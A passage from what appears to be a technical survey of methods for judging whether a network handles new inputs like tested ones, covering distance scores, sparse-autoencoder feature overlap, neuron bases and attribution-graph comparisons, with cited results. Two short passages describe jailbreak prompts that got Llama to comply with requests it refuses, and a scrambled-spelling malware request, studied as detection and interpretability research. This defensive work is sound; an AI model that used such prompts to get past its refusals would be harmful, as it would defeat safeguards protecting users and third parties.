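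Retraining the same network can change the results too. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, trained 100 copies of a digit classifier. The AUROC of likelihood-based surprise for detecting altered images ranged from 0.88 to 0.96 across the copies. Distance-based surprise was more stable and more accurate, with an average of 0.97, but it averaged only 0.84 for more realistic changes, such as lower contrast. The tester may not need to store all the training activations, since using a random third of them reduced the performance of distance-based surprise very little.

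Choosing directions within a layer poses the same problem as choosing the layer. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, kept only the principal components that best separated ImageNet from one set of unfamiliar images. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average, but components chosen for one set made detection worse on others. They also gradually replaced one classifier's covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which turns Mahalanobis distance into ordinary straight-line distance. Detection steadily improved even though the matrix described the familiar data less and less accurately. Describing the tested activations accurately therefore does not guarantee good detection.

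### Does an unusual activation mean different processing?

If two inputs gave a transformer exactly the same activations at every token position in some layer, all later layers would process them identically, because those layers receive nothing else. The earlier layers could still have computed those activations in different ways. In practice, the activations of different inputs almost never match exactly, and later layers may process two inputs very differently even when the distance between their activations is small.

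In the example with four tested activations, suppose the rest of the network only adds the two numbers. It then processes (0,3), the most unusual point by every score, the same way as the tested points. Now suppose it also contains a neuron that reverses the answer and is active only when both numbers are close to zero. This neuron is inactive on all four tested inputs but active at (0,0), where the Mahalanobis distance is zero. The Mahalanobis distance gives the wrong result in both cases because it depends only on where the activations lie, not on what the later layers do with them.

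An activation can also move because the content of the input changed. A language model has to represent different numbers when it adds 97 and 85 than when it adds 44 and 22, even if it uses the same components in the same way. Straight-line distance doesn't distinguish this from a change of method. Mahalanobis distance can allow for it if the tested set contains many different sums, because the activations will then have a large variance along the directions that represent the numbers. This helps only with the kinds of variation that the tester included.

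Conversely, an unfamiliar input can produce a familiar activation. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, because the training task didn't require features that distinguish dogs from cats. This is a failure at OOD detection, but it may be the correct result for a test of whether the mechanism is the same, since the classifier probably does process a dog much as it processes a cat. The classifier's answer is still bound to be wrong, because "dog" isn't one of its classes.

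This overlap shrinks slowly as models get larger. In the same study, a linear classifier trained on labeled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images had an AUROC below 0.95 on a difficult comparison, even with the largest model tested. A distance score did worse, as expected for a method that uses no such labels.

None of these experiments establishes which mechanism the network used. That takes models with planted rules, on which researchers have also tried these distances.

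### Does an unusual activation mean a wrong answer?

A distance score could be useful even without identifying the mechanism if it predicted where the behavior fails. Kim and colleagues found some support for this. They sorted the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images by surprise and found that accuracy fell as they included more surprising ones. Accuracy was lowest when they started with the most surprising images.

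In practice, the comparison that matters is between distance scores and output confidence. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) compares them on three image datasets and on IMDB, a set of film reviews that a small transformer classified as positive or negative. Weiss and Tonella trained 100 models per dataset and used each score to sort the test inputs, aiming to put misclassified ones first. A random order scores about 50 on their scale, and higher is better. Each table cell gives the result for the ordinary test set, followed by the result for a test set that also contains corrupted inputs, such as blurred images or reviews with typing errors.

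| Dataset | Distance-based surprise | Mahalanobis surprise | Output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 92.5 / 69.7 | 89.9 / 68.6 | 98.2 / 88.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 76.7 / 71.5 | 64.3 / 64.3 | 86.4 / 72.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 61.2 / 57.9 | 56.1 / 53.0 | 70.8 / 68.8 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 66.2 / 65.2 | 65.8 / 64.1 | 73.5 / 68.9 |

Surprise helped somewhat to predict errors in every case, but confidence predicted them better. Sorting the digits took about one second with confidence and almost 18 minutes with distance-based surprise. The distance scores did better at choosing which inputs to add to the training data, perhaps because an unusual input may be worth learning from even if the model already gets it right. For corrupted film reviews, both surprise scores clearly outperformed DeepGini, a score based on the output probabilities.

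Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, reached a similar conclusion with a wider range of shifts, including new subtypes of familiar classes, corrupted images and entirely new classes. They measured the error rate among the predictions that a system keeps, averaged over all possible cutoffs. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, the error rate was 18.8 percent with Mahalanobis distance and 8.6 percent with output confidence, for test images from the same source as the training data. Mahalanobis distance did better on some new classes. When they trained a house-number classifier without some of the digits, the error rate was 12.4 percent with Mahalanobis distance and 14.7 percent with confidence. No method they tested beat confidence across the whole range of shifts.

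They also found that rounding can make confidence look worse than it is. In a very accurate classifier, many top probabilities are so close to 1 that a computer rounds them to exactly 1 and can no longer rank them. For CIFAR-10, the AUROC of confidence for detecting errors was 0.95 with 64-bit numbers, 0.86 with 32-bit numbers and 0.69 with 16-bit numbers. A study that reports that distance outperforms confidence should therefore state the numerical precision it used.

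A better distance score wouldn't catch all of a network's errors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated perfect OOD detection by using the known labels to reject every unfamiliar image and accept every familiar one. They tested 54 combinations of datasets and networks. When the unfamiliar images came from new classes, this perfect detector typically missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors, because the network also makes mistakes on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or altered by an attacker.

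A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would also reject many correct answers. In one example from Guérin and colleagues, brightening the images lowered a classifier's accuracy from 93.7 to 80.4 percent, so if the brightened images count as unfamiliar, about four in five of the rejected answers are right. The cutoff for how much brightening makes an image unfamiliar is also partly arbitrary, whereas an answer is either right or wrong. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating detectors on whether they catch errors.

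The same issue arises with text. Li, Lu and colleagues tested whether energy and other scores based on the logits could flag examples from two unfamiliar datasets, SNLI and QNLI. The model was BART, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With a cutoff that passed 95 percent of familiar examples, more than 95 percent of SNLI and more than 92 percent of QNLI also passed. Both results count as failures on the benchmark. But SNLI poses the same task with different sentences, so BART may well answer many of its examples correctly, and accepting them could be the right decision. The task in QNLI is to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, which BART wasn't trained to do.

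In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied seven coverage measures to language models including BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. Most of these measures count how many neurons or ranges of activation a test suite has reached. The researchers altered test inputs and compared the alterations that caused errors with the harmless ones. The inputs that caused errors increased coverage by only 0.32 percent more than the harmless ones did. Nearly all of the increase in coverage came from the inputs being new. The measures were better at capturing variety, and in 26 of 33 configurations they correctly reflected how widely the test inputs were spread.

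The choice of reference inputs is easier to improve. The classifiers that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified a few of their training images, and the activations of those images were often far from the rest of their class. Including them widens the region that counts as normal. One simple detector draws a box around the activations of each class. Removing the misclassified images from its reference set raised the share of errors it caught from 75 to 77 percent, with almost no increase in false alarms. A tester can likewise compare new inputs only with tested inputs on which the behavior held.

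## Overlap of sparse autoencoder features

Two inputs can have very different activations because the network processes them differently or only because they are about different subjects. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits an activation into features, many of which people can label by reading the texts that activate them. A tester can then compare two inputs feature by feature.

### How an SAE rewrites an activation

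An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one, usually at a single layer. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, use a version with two steps:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz

Here x is the activation at one token. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix W and adds a list of constants b, and the ReLU function replaces every negative result with zero. This gives z, which contains one number per feature, most of them zero. The decoder D holds a fixed direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength in z and adds the results to get x̂, the reconstruction. The difference x - x̂ is the reconstruction error. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, an activation has 4,096 numbers, and the SAE that Suresh and colleagues used has 65,536 features.

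Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖x - Dz‖² + λ × (total strength of all features)

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstructions and the second penalizes the total strength of the features, with λ setting the balance. Suppose an activation is (3,4) and the SAE has three features with directions (1,0), (0,1) and (0.6,0.8). The activation equals 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, for a total strength of 7. It also equals 5 times the third, for a total of 5. Both reconstructions are exact, so the second term favors the one with the lower total, which uses a single feature. Instead of using this second term, a TopK SAE keeps the k strongest features at each token and sets the rest to zero.

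### Four ways to compare two inputs

Suppose features 3, 17, 42, 88 and 105 are active on a tested input, and features 3, 17, 42 and 210 are active on a new one. The table adds made-up activation strengths and the share of a large text collection on which each feature is active.

| Feature | Strength on tested input | Strength on new input | How often active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 99% |
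| 17 | 8 | 8 | 99% |
| 42 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 88 | 4 | 0 | 1% |
| 105 | 2 | 0 | 1% |
| 210 | 0 | 6 | 0.1% |

The Jaccard overlap is 3/6, or 0.5, because the inputs share three of the six features. But features 3 and 17 are active on nearly everything, so sharing them means little. Without them, the inputs share one feature out of four and the overlap is 0.25.

The cosine between the two columns of strengths also reflects how active each feature is. It is 0.86 for all six features and 0.04 without features 3 and 17. Those two common features are also the strongest, so they account for almost the whole score.

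A frequency-weighted overlap avoids having to decide which features to drop. Each feature gets the weight log(1/p), where p is how often it is active, and the overlap is the total weight of the shared features divided by the total weight of all of them. Features 3 and 17 have almost no weight, feature 210 has the most, and the overlap is 0.13.

These three scores compare the new input with one tested input at a time. To compare it with the whole tested set, a tester can take the highest score or the average. The average is lower when the tested set is varied, because even a typical new input will resemble only some of the set.

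The fourth method, which Johnston and colleagues also use, compares the new input with the whole tested set at once. It counts the features that are active on the new input but were not active on any tested input. If feature 210 is the only such feature, the count is 1. The count depends heavily on the size of the tested set. A feature that is active on one input in 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of being absent from 1,000 tested inputs, so an ordinary input with five such features will have about two that count as new, on average. With 10,000 tested inputs, it will almost never have any.

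### Token positions, pooling and thresholds

An SAE gives a separate list of features for every token, so the tester must choose which lists to compare. The last token is a common choice because the model predicts the next word from there, but the features that determine an answer may be active earlier. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku ended a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". Features for that word were active on the line break before the second line, so comparing only the last tokens would have missed them. Changing these features at the line break altered the final word, while the same change at other tokens had no effect.

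The alternative is to pool, for example by listing every feature active anywhere in the prompt. Longer prompts then have longer lists. If a short prompt activates 50 features and a long one activates the same 50 plus 150 others, their overlap is only 0.25. Pooling also discards order, so the list doesn't show whether a feature was active on the question or on an example before it.

By default, a feature counts as active at any strength above zero, so a strength of 0.01 counts as much as 10. A higher threshold removes noise but can also remove a weak feature that matters. A TopK SAE fixes the number of active features at each token in advance, so that number can't be used to detect an unusual input. Suresh and colleagues avoided TopK SAEs for this reason.

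### Typos and the number of active features

Suresh and colleagues asked whether unfamiliar text activates more features. They trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain no typos, so misspelled words are new to the model. Each token is a single character, so a typo can't change how a word splits into tokens. They altered a chosen share of the words by swapping neighboring letters, substituting a letter from a nearby key or changing the capitalization. In a sample of 50 stories, they counted the distinct features active anywhere in the text at layer 6. The count rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words, and was nearly 30 percent higher when every word had a typo.

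They then added typos to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. With typos in 5 percent of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7 to 51.0 percent. GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1 to 74.9 percent and GPT-5-thinking-nano from 91.3 to 86.5 percent. In Llama, the only one of the three whose activations they could record, the number of active features rose with the share of words with typos.

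Llama's score may have fallen so far partly because of the test used. The researchers repeated the experiment on MMLU-CF, a version of MMLU designed to exclude questions that models saw in training. With typos in 75 percent of the words, Llama's score fell from 53.7 to 46.3 percent, less than half the drop on MMLU despite 15 times as many typos. The number of active features rose by up to 10 percent.

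Suresh and colleagues score a single input by combining the reconstruction error and the active features into an energy score, which is unrelated to the energy score computed from logits.

energy = ‖x - Dz‖²/s + Σ zᵢ log((1 - pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is how often that feature is active in the training data. A reconstruction error of twice the median adds 2 to the energy. A feature with a strength of 2 adds 9.2 if it is active 1 percent of the time, adds nothing if it is active half the time, and subtracts 9.2 if it is active 99 percent of the time. An input can therefore also get a high energy because its common features are weak.

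The table gives the AUROC of three scores for telling stories with typos from clean ones. Entropy measures how uncertain the model's predictions are.

| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| SAE energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The SAE improves modestly on Mahalanobis distance, which needs no second network. A threshold two standard deviations above the average for clean stories accepted 97.7 percent of clean stories and flagged 99.8 percent of those with typos in 80 percent of their words. Suresh and colleagues note that the best threshold depends on the type and intensity of the shift, which a tester usually won't know in advance.

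### Does the score predict failures?

In the MMLU experiment, the number of active features rises with the error rate. Suresh and colleagues do not test whether Llama is more likely to fail on the individual questions with the most active features or the highest energy. Typos could raise both the feature count and the error rate separately. For example, misspellings might add about the same number of features to every question, while Llama fails only when a typo falls on a key word. The average feature count and the error rate would then rise together as typos increased, but among questions with the same share of typos, the count would not help identify the failures.

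The energy score also rises for text without mistakes. In the small model, clean stories averaged 527.9 and stories with typos in half their words averaged 568.7, but Shakespeare averaged 600.4. The score measures unfamiliarity, and an unfamiliar style does not necessarily cause errors.

Suresh and colleagues come closest to testing behavior on individual prompts with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. Of 9,938 such prompts, 46 percent worked on Llama. A detector based only on the number of extra active features correctly classified 67.8 percent of the prompts as successful or unsuccessful, compared with 54 percent for always guessing "unsuccessful". The count therefore predicts behavior on individual prompts to some extent, but they don't compare it with output confidence on the same prompts, so it's unclear whether a tester would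 need the SAE.

They also retrained part of Llama so that its features on successful jailbreaks moved toward the average for unsuccessful ones. On 1,988 prompts left out of training, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46 to 7 percent. This suggests the features are related to refusal, although retraining can also change other things in a model. In another experiment, the same method raised Llama's score on questions about error-filled speech transcripts from 49.5 to 58.3 percent. It also raised the score on clean text from 60.0 to 67.9 percent, so most of the gain probably didn't come from correcting the response to unfamiliar input.

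### The same text in two languages

Translation changes almost every token but keeps the meaning, so it helps check whether shared features reflect content. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce the output of a model's MLP blocks. For paragraphs in English, French and Chinese, they listed every feature active anywhere in a paragraph and computed the Jaccard overlap with the list for its translation. They used unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline. Translations shared the most features in the middle layers, while features near the input and output were mostly specific to one language. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did.

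Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, later found that this overlap increases with the length of the text. They considered two explanations. One was that spurious activations, or features unrelated to meaning, might dominate the score. The other was that the model might build up a fuller representation as it reads. To test these, they compared the first and last sentences of paired English and French paragraphs. The last sentences usually overlapped more than the first. When they paired unrelated paragraphs instead, the first sentences usually overlapped more. Both results favor the second explanation, though Jermyn and Gurnee present them as preliminary. A tester who used one cutoff for all prompts would therefore tend to pass long translations and reject short ones. To avoid this, the tester would need to set the cutoff using a separate baseline of unrelated texts for each length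 and position.

Overlap is stronger evidence when researchers also show that the shared features matter. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) trained SAEs on Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B and found features for concepts such as number, gender and tense that were active in many languages. Ablating only these shared features reduced classifier performance to near chance across languages.

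Shared features don't guarantee equal performance. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on different mixtures of languages to find out why performance favors the dominant one. The models used very similar features in every language but turned them into words through language-specific processing. A model could therefore have high feature overlap in its middle layers and still answer correctly in English but incorrectly in another language.

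The SAE's training can also inflate the overlap. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* adds a training term that rewards the SAE for producing similar features when the same problem appears in different languages, so high overlap is partly a product of that training. The study therefore also swaps the values of shared features between languages while the model is running and measures how much the output changes. If the features play the same role in both languages, the output should change little.

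### Unstable features and hidden differences

Two SAEs trained on the same model can contain different features. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m, a small language model. For each value of k, they trained three SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They called a feature stable if both of the other SAEs had a feature pointing in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of at least 0.7. The share of stable features was 64.2 percent with k = 64, 55.7 percent with k = 128, and only 3.4 percent with k = 256, where most features were rarely or never active. They also cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared only about 30 percent of their features.

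Two testers could therefore compute different overlaps for the same pair of inputs. Total counts are more robust, and Suresh and colleagues got nearly identical energy results from SAEs trained from three more random starts. A tester could compute overlap scores from stable features only. Lim and colleagues identified these from a single SAE with an AUROC of 0.87, using six simple statistics such as how close a feature's direction is to those of its ten nearest neighbors. Matched features also tended to be active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 for the two smaller values of k. But an unstable feature may still carry information that affects the answer, so dropping it can hide a real difference.

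A feature may also fail to represent the same concept in a new setting. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2, an open model from Google, that indicate whether a question is answerable. They chose the features that worked best on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, where the best feature was about 80% accurate. Some of these features also worked well on equations with missing values, but they did badly on yes-or-no questions from BoolQ. At an earlier layer, the researchers found other features that worked on BoolQ, equations and questions about celebrities, but searching on SQuAD did not select them. Combining several features worked no better on new datasets than using the best single one. Low overlap between the features active on two unanswerable questions could therefore mean that the model handles the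 questions differently, or that the SAE has split one concept into several features. Linear classifiers trained directly on the activations were about 90% accurate on SQuAD but also inconsistent on other datasets, so the problem is not unique to SAEs.

Overlap scores also miss differences in the reconstruction error. For example, an SAE whose only feature has the direction (1,0) reconstructs the activations (3,0.5) and (3,-0.5) identically, as 3 times that feature, so they match perfectly on every overlap score. The rest of the model still receives the original activations, and a later neuron that responds to the second number can produce opposite outputs for them. The energy score can't distinguish them either, because their errors differ only in direction, not size. The transcoder used by Lindsey and colleagues also leaves errors, which they include in their analysis as parts they can't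 interpret. They report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Finally, a model can use the same feature in different ways. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations to change its behavior. Adding the vector at four different strengths steered the model toward four different tasks. Jaccard overlap does not measure strength, and cosine similarity does not change when all the features are scaled by the same factor. Hewitt trained the vector to do this, so the result shows that strength can change what a direction does, but not how often this happens with ordinary features. What a feature does also depends on its connections to other features, which a list of active features does not include.

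### Using neurons instead

Some of these problems come from the SAE, and several researchers argued in late 2026 that the model's own neurons would work better. These neurons are the hidden units of the MLP blocks, and each adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Researchers had mostly abandoned them because one neuron is often active on unrelated inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what each neuron contributes to the output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

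Computing overlap scores from neurons instead of sparse autoencoder features would remove two sources of error. Everyone who studies a given model has the same neurons, so the score can't depend on the random initialization of an autoencoder. The neurons' contributions also account for the whole output of an MLP block, with no reconstruction error, although they leave out the attention heads. A tester should count positive and negative activations separately, because they push the output in opposite directions. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued for using neurons and estimated that about 90 percent of them have one main function when counted this way.

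Shared neurons can still be misleading evidence that a network processed two inputs the same way. In Llama 3.1 8B, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that adds the name "John" to two unrelated answers, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the writer of the Gospel of John. An overlap score would count this neuron as shared by the two questions. It makes the same contribution to both answers, but the model has to recall a different fact for each.

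The number of neurons is a bigger practical obstacle. Neurons are rarely exactly zero, so a tester needs a rule for which ones count as active. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe neurons as sparse, a claim they tested by keeping only the most active ones at each token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied a similar test to 23 models and measured how many neurons each must keep for its prediction loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. If two inputs each activate 286,000 neurons and differ in only 100 of them, their Jaccard overlap is 0.999, even if those 100 determine the answer.

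When measuring overlap, a tester could count only the neurons that affected the output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and they built a method that uses gradients to estimate each neuron's effect on a particular output. A tester could use these estimates to exclude neurons that are active on both inputs but affect neither answer, which would otherwise raise the overlap.

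## Comparing attribution graphs from different prompts

An attribution graph shows how features affected one another on a particular prompt, which a list of active features can't show. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that most later studies use.

### Building a graph for one prompt

A feature's effect is hard to trace through an MLP block because it passes through many neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda replaced the blocks with transcoders. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input.

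1. Replace all the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, measure how far the transcoder's output is from each real MLP output, and add the difference back as an error term. The rebuilt computation then gives exactly the same output as the model.
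3. Freeze each head's attention weights, called its attention pattern, at their values on this prompt. Freeze the rescaling factors too.
4. Compute the direct effect of every active feature on every later one. With the other parts frozen, this is a simple product.
5. Draw a node for each token, each active feature at each position, each error term and each likely output token. The direct effects are the edges.
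6. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

The product in step 4 is

effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight of the connection from s to t)

If a feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a later feature has a weight of 1.5, it adds 2 × 1.5 = 3 to the later feature's input. The later feature's total input is the sum of all its incoming edges, and the feature is active if this total exceeds its threshold.

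Pruning is necessary because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that those entering each node add up to 1. If A is the resulting table, A² contains the strengths of all two-step routes, A³ those of all three-step routes, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I - A)⁻¹ - I

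where I is the identity matrix. By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, which is usually about a tenth of them.

### What the graph leaves out

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that a head attended to that word because it came after "Aunt".

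The same gap can leave the whole decision out of the graph for a multiple-choice question. When Claude correctly picked option B for the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer to features on the tokens of option B, but not to anything that identified 1945 as correct. A model that picks B because 1945 is correct and one that just favors the second option could have nearly the same graph.

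Error nodes are another gap, because they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops there. When a request for malware had scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues couldn't find what had triggered the refusal. Transcoders do worst on text unlike their training data, which is also where a tester most needs to know how the model is processing the input.

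Attribution graphs also omit inactive features. For example, Claude has "can't answer" features that a familiar name suppresses. To explain why Claude answered a question about a familiar person, a researcher may need to know what turned these features off.

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP block's output using a different computation from the block's own. Ameisen and colleagues checked for this by ablating features in the original model. They found a Spearman correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect. When they changed activations, the computation rebuilt from transcoders predicted the direction of the effects fairly well one layer later, but its errors grew over further layers.

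### Four ways to compare two graphs

Suppose a model answers "Austin" to two differently worded questions about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. To keep the example small, the graphs include only three features and the output.

| Edge | First graph | Second graph |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | 4 | 1 |
| Texas → "say Austin" | 4 | none |
| Dallas → "say Austin" | none | 4 |
| "say Austin" → output | 4 | 4 |
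| Texas → output | none | 1 |

In the first graph, the model works out the state and then its capital. In the second, it mostly goes straight from Dallas to Austin. The difference could come from attention, which determines whether information about Dallas or about Texas reaches the last token. Without the Texas feature, the output would lose all its support in the first graph but only a fifth in the second. The direct route might also fail for a city the model doesn't associate with its state capital.

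**Shared nodes.** Both graphs have the same four nodes, so their Jaccard overlap is 1 and the difference is invisible.

**Shared edges.** The graphs share two of the five edges, an overlap of 0.4. The weighted overlap is the sum of the smaller of each edge's two weights divided by the sum of the larger ones, which is 5/17, or 0.29. If an edge is positive in one graph and negative in the other, the tester should count it as unshared.

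**Aligned supernodes.** A supernode is a group of features that do the same job on a prompt. If the second question were about Oakland, its graph would contain the features "Oakland", "California" and "say Sacramento", and would share none with the first graph even if the model used the same two steps. Grouping the features as "city", "state" and "say the capital" makes the graphs comparable, and the tester can compute the edge scores between groups. The result depends on who or what does the grouping.

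**Graph kernels.** A graph kernel counts small pieces of each graph, multiplies the matching counts and adds up the products:

k(G, H) = Σ nₚ(G) × nₚ(H)

Here nₚ(G) is the number of times piece p occurs in graph G. Dividing k(G, H) by √(k(G, G) × k(H, H)) gives a score of 1 for identical graphs. If the pieces are directed paths with labeled nodes, each graph in the example has six, two of which occur in both graphs, so the score is 2/6, or 0.33.

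The Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel instead gives each node an extra label that lists the nodes with edges into it, and can repeat this to cover longer routes. After one round, each graph has eight labels and the two graphs share six, for a score of 0.75. The two kernels give the same pair of graphs different scores, so the tester has to choose which pieces to compare before looking at the results. A kernel that ignores the labels compares only shape, and would match a two-step chain about geography with one about chemistry.

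### Different entities, same kind of question

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) compared graphs from Gemma 2 2B for 97 entities in four domains. Every question required two steps: from a city to its state and then the state's capital, from a character to a book and then the book's author, from a product to a company and then the company's founder, or from a work to its painter and then the painter's first name. For each entity, the paper used five differently worded prompts with the same answer.

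Features were grouped into supernodes according to where each was most active on further prompts. A feature that was always most active on "Texas" was put in the Texas supernode, and a later-layer feature that was active just before "Austin" was put in "Say (Austin)". The table gives the average Jaccard overlap of the features in two graphs, and the share of common features that belonged to the same supernode in both.

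| Domain | Pairs | All layers | Early layers | Late layers | Same supernode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cities | 1,225 | 0.465 | 0.543 | 0.293 | 76.6% |
| Books | 210 | 0.308 | 0.347 | 0.184 | 47.5% |
| Products | 91 | 0.364 | 0.496 | 0.164 | 65.2% |
| Paintings | 66 | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.212 | 71.0% |

The 1,592 pairs are pairs of different entities (fifty cities, for example, make 1,225 pairs), although Birardi and Paulo present the overlap as stability across phrasings. The table therefore shows how similar the graphs for Dallas and Oakland are, rather than the graphs for two wordings of the Dallas question. For rewordings, Birardi and Paulo report that each feature's activation pattern was consistent, with a stability above 0.90 in every domain. This measures each feature separately, so two graphs could still contain different features.

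The overlap was 1.4 to 3.0 times as high in early layers as in late ones, as expected if the model processes similar questions in the same way and then produces different answers. Another 10 to 17 percent of the shared features changed supernode, often in a way that suits the new answer. For example, 15 features moved from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)" between the Dallas and Oakland prompts. The rest changed inconsistently. In the book domain, these made up 39.7 percent of the shared features, but Birardi and Paulo suspect that their software had trouble matching literary names.

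They also tested whether the supernodes affect the answer by suppressing the groups for one city and amplifying those for another. This produced the second city's state capital in 72.8 percent of 2,450 swaps, compared with 0.7 percent for random features and 4.2 percent for the features with the most influence in the graph. The groups clearly matter to the answer, but the comparison exaggerates their advantage, because they counted the best of seven combinations of groups for the supernodes and didn't do this for the most influential features. In an earlier test with Dallas as the target, they did do this for both, using the supernode labels, and the 200 most influential features worked for 82 percent of the other states, the same as the supernodes.

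If Gemma answers all these questions with the same two steps, then two prompts can use the same mechanism even when their feature overlap is below 0.5. A tester who required an overlap of at least 0.5 would reject most of the city pairs.

### Graphs for a concept instead of a word

An attribution graph normally explains why the model produced a particular token. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) instead traces a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in the model's activations. The paper studies toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, mainly in Gemma 2 2B.

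The next-token graph and the concept graph can differ greatly for the same prompt. When Palit and colleagues ablated features found only in the toxicity graph, the average toxicity score fell from 102.5 to 41.3 and the next token never changed. Ablating features found only in the next-token graph changed the token every time but lowered the toxicity score by only 0.7. The separation was less complete for truthfulness, where ablating features found only in the concept graph changed the next token in 25 percent of cases. A tester therefore has to choose a target that corresponds to the tested behavior before comparing two prompts.

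Palit and colleagues conclude that concept graphs from different prompts share a core but differ at the periphery. For each concept, they took the features that best predicted the probe's score and counted how often these appeared in the graphs of 100 prompts. These features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

This is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it sounds. A feature that is absent from nearly every prompt can't predict much, so choosing the best predictors favors common features. The comparison also leaves out the graphs' edges, and a high ratio doesn't mean that two particular prompts share many features. The reported Jaccard overlap of about 0.9 is between neighboring layers for the same prompt, so it doesn't measure overlap between prompts.

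Some of the common features may reflect the dataset more than the concept. The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases, but it was almost equally active on positive and negative reviews. Palit and colleagues think it detects the type of text. A reasoning feature that appeared in 71 prompts was active on comparisons such as "formal or casual", which were common in the reasoning questions. Two inputs could share such a feature because they have the same format, even if the model reaches its judgments differently.

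### Adding one irrelevant word

Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, added one word to the end of each of 900 questions from three benchmarks. Some words were polite, some were random, such as "banana", and others were insults of increasing severity. The correct answers stayed the same, but when the models had to answer with one token, a random word lowered Gemma 2 2B's accuracy from 24.4 to 15.7 percent. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant.

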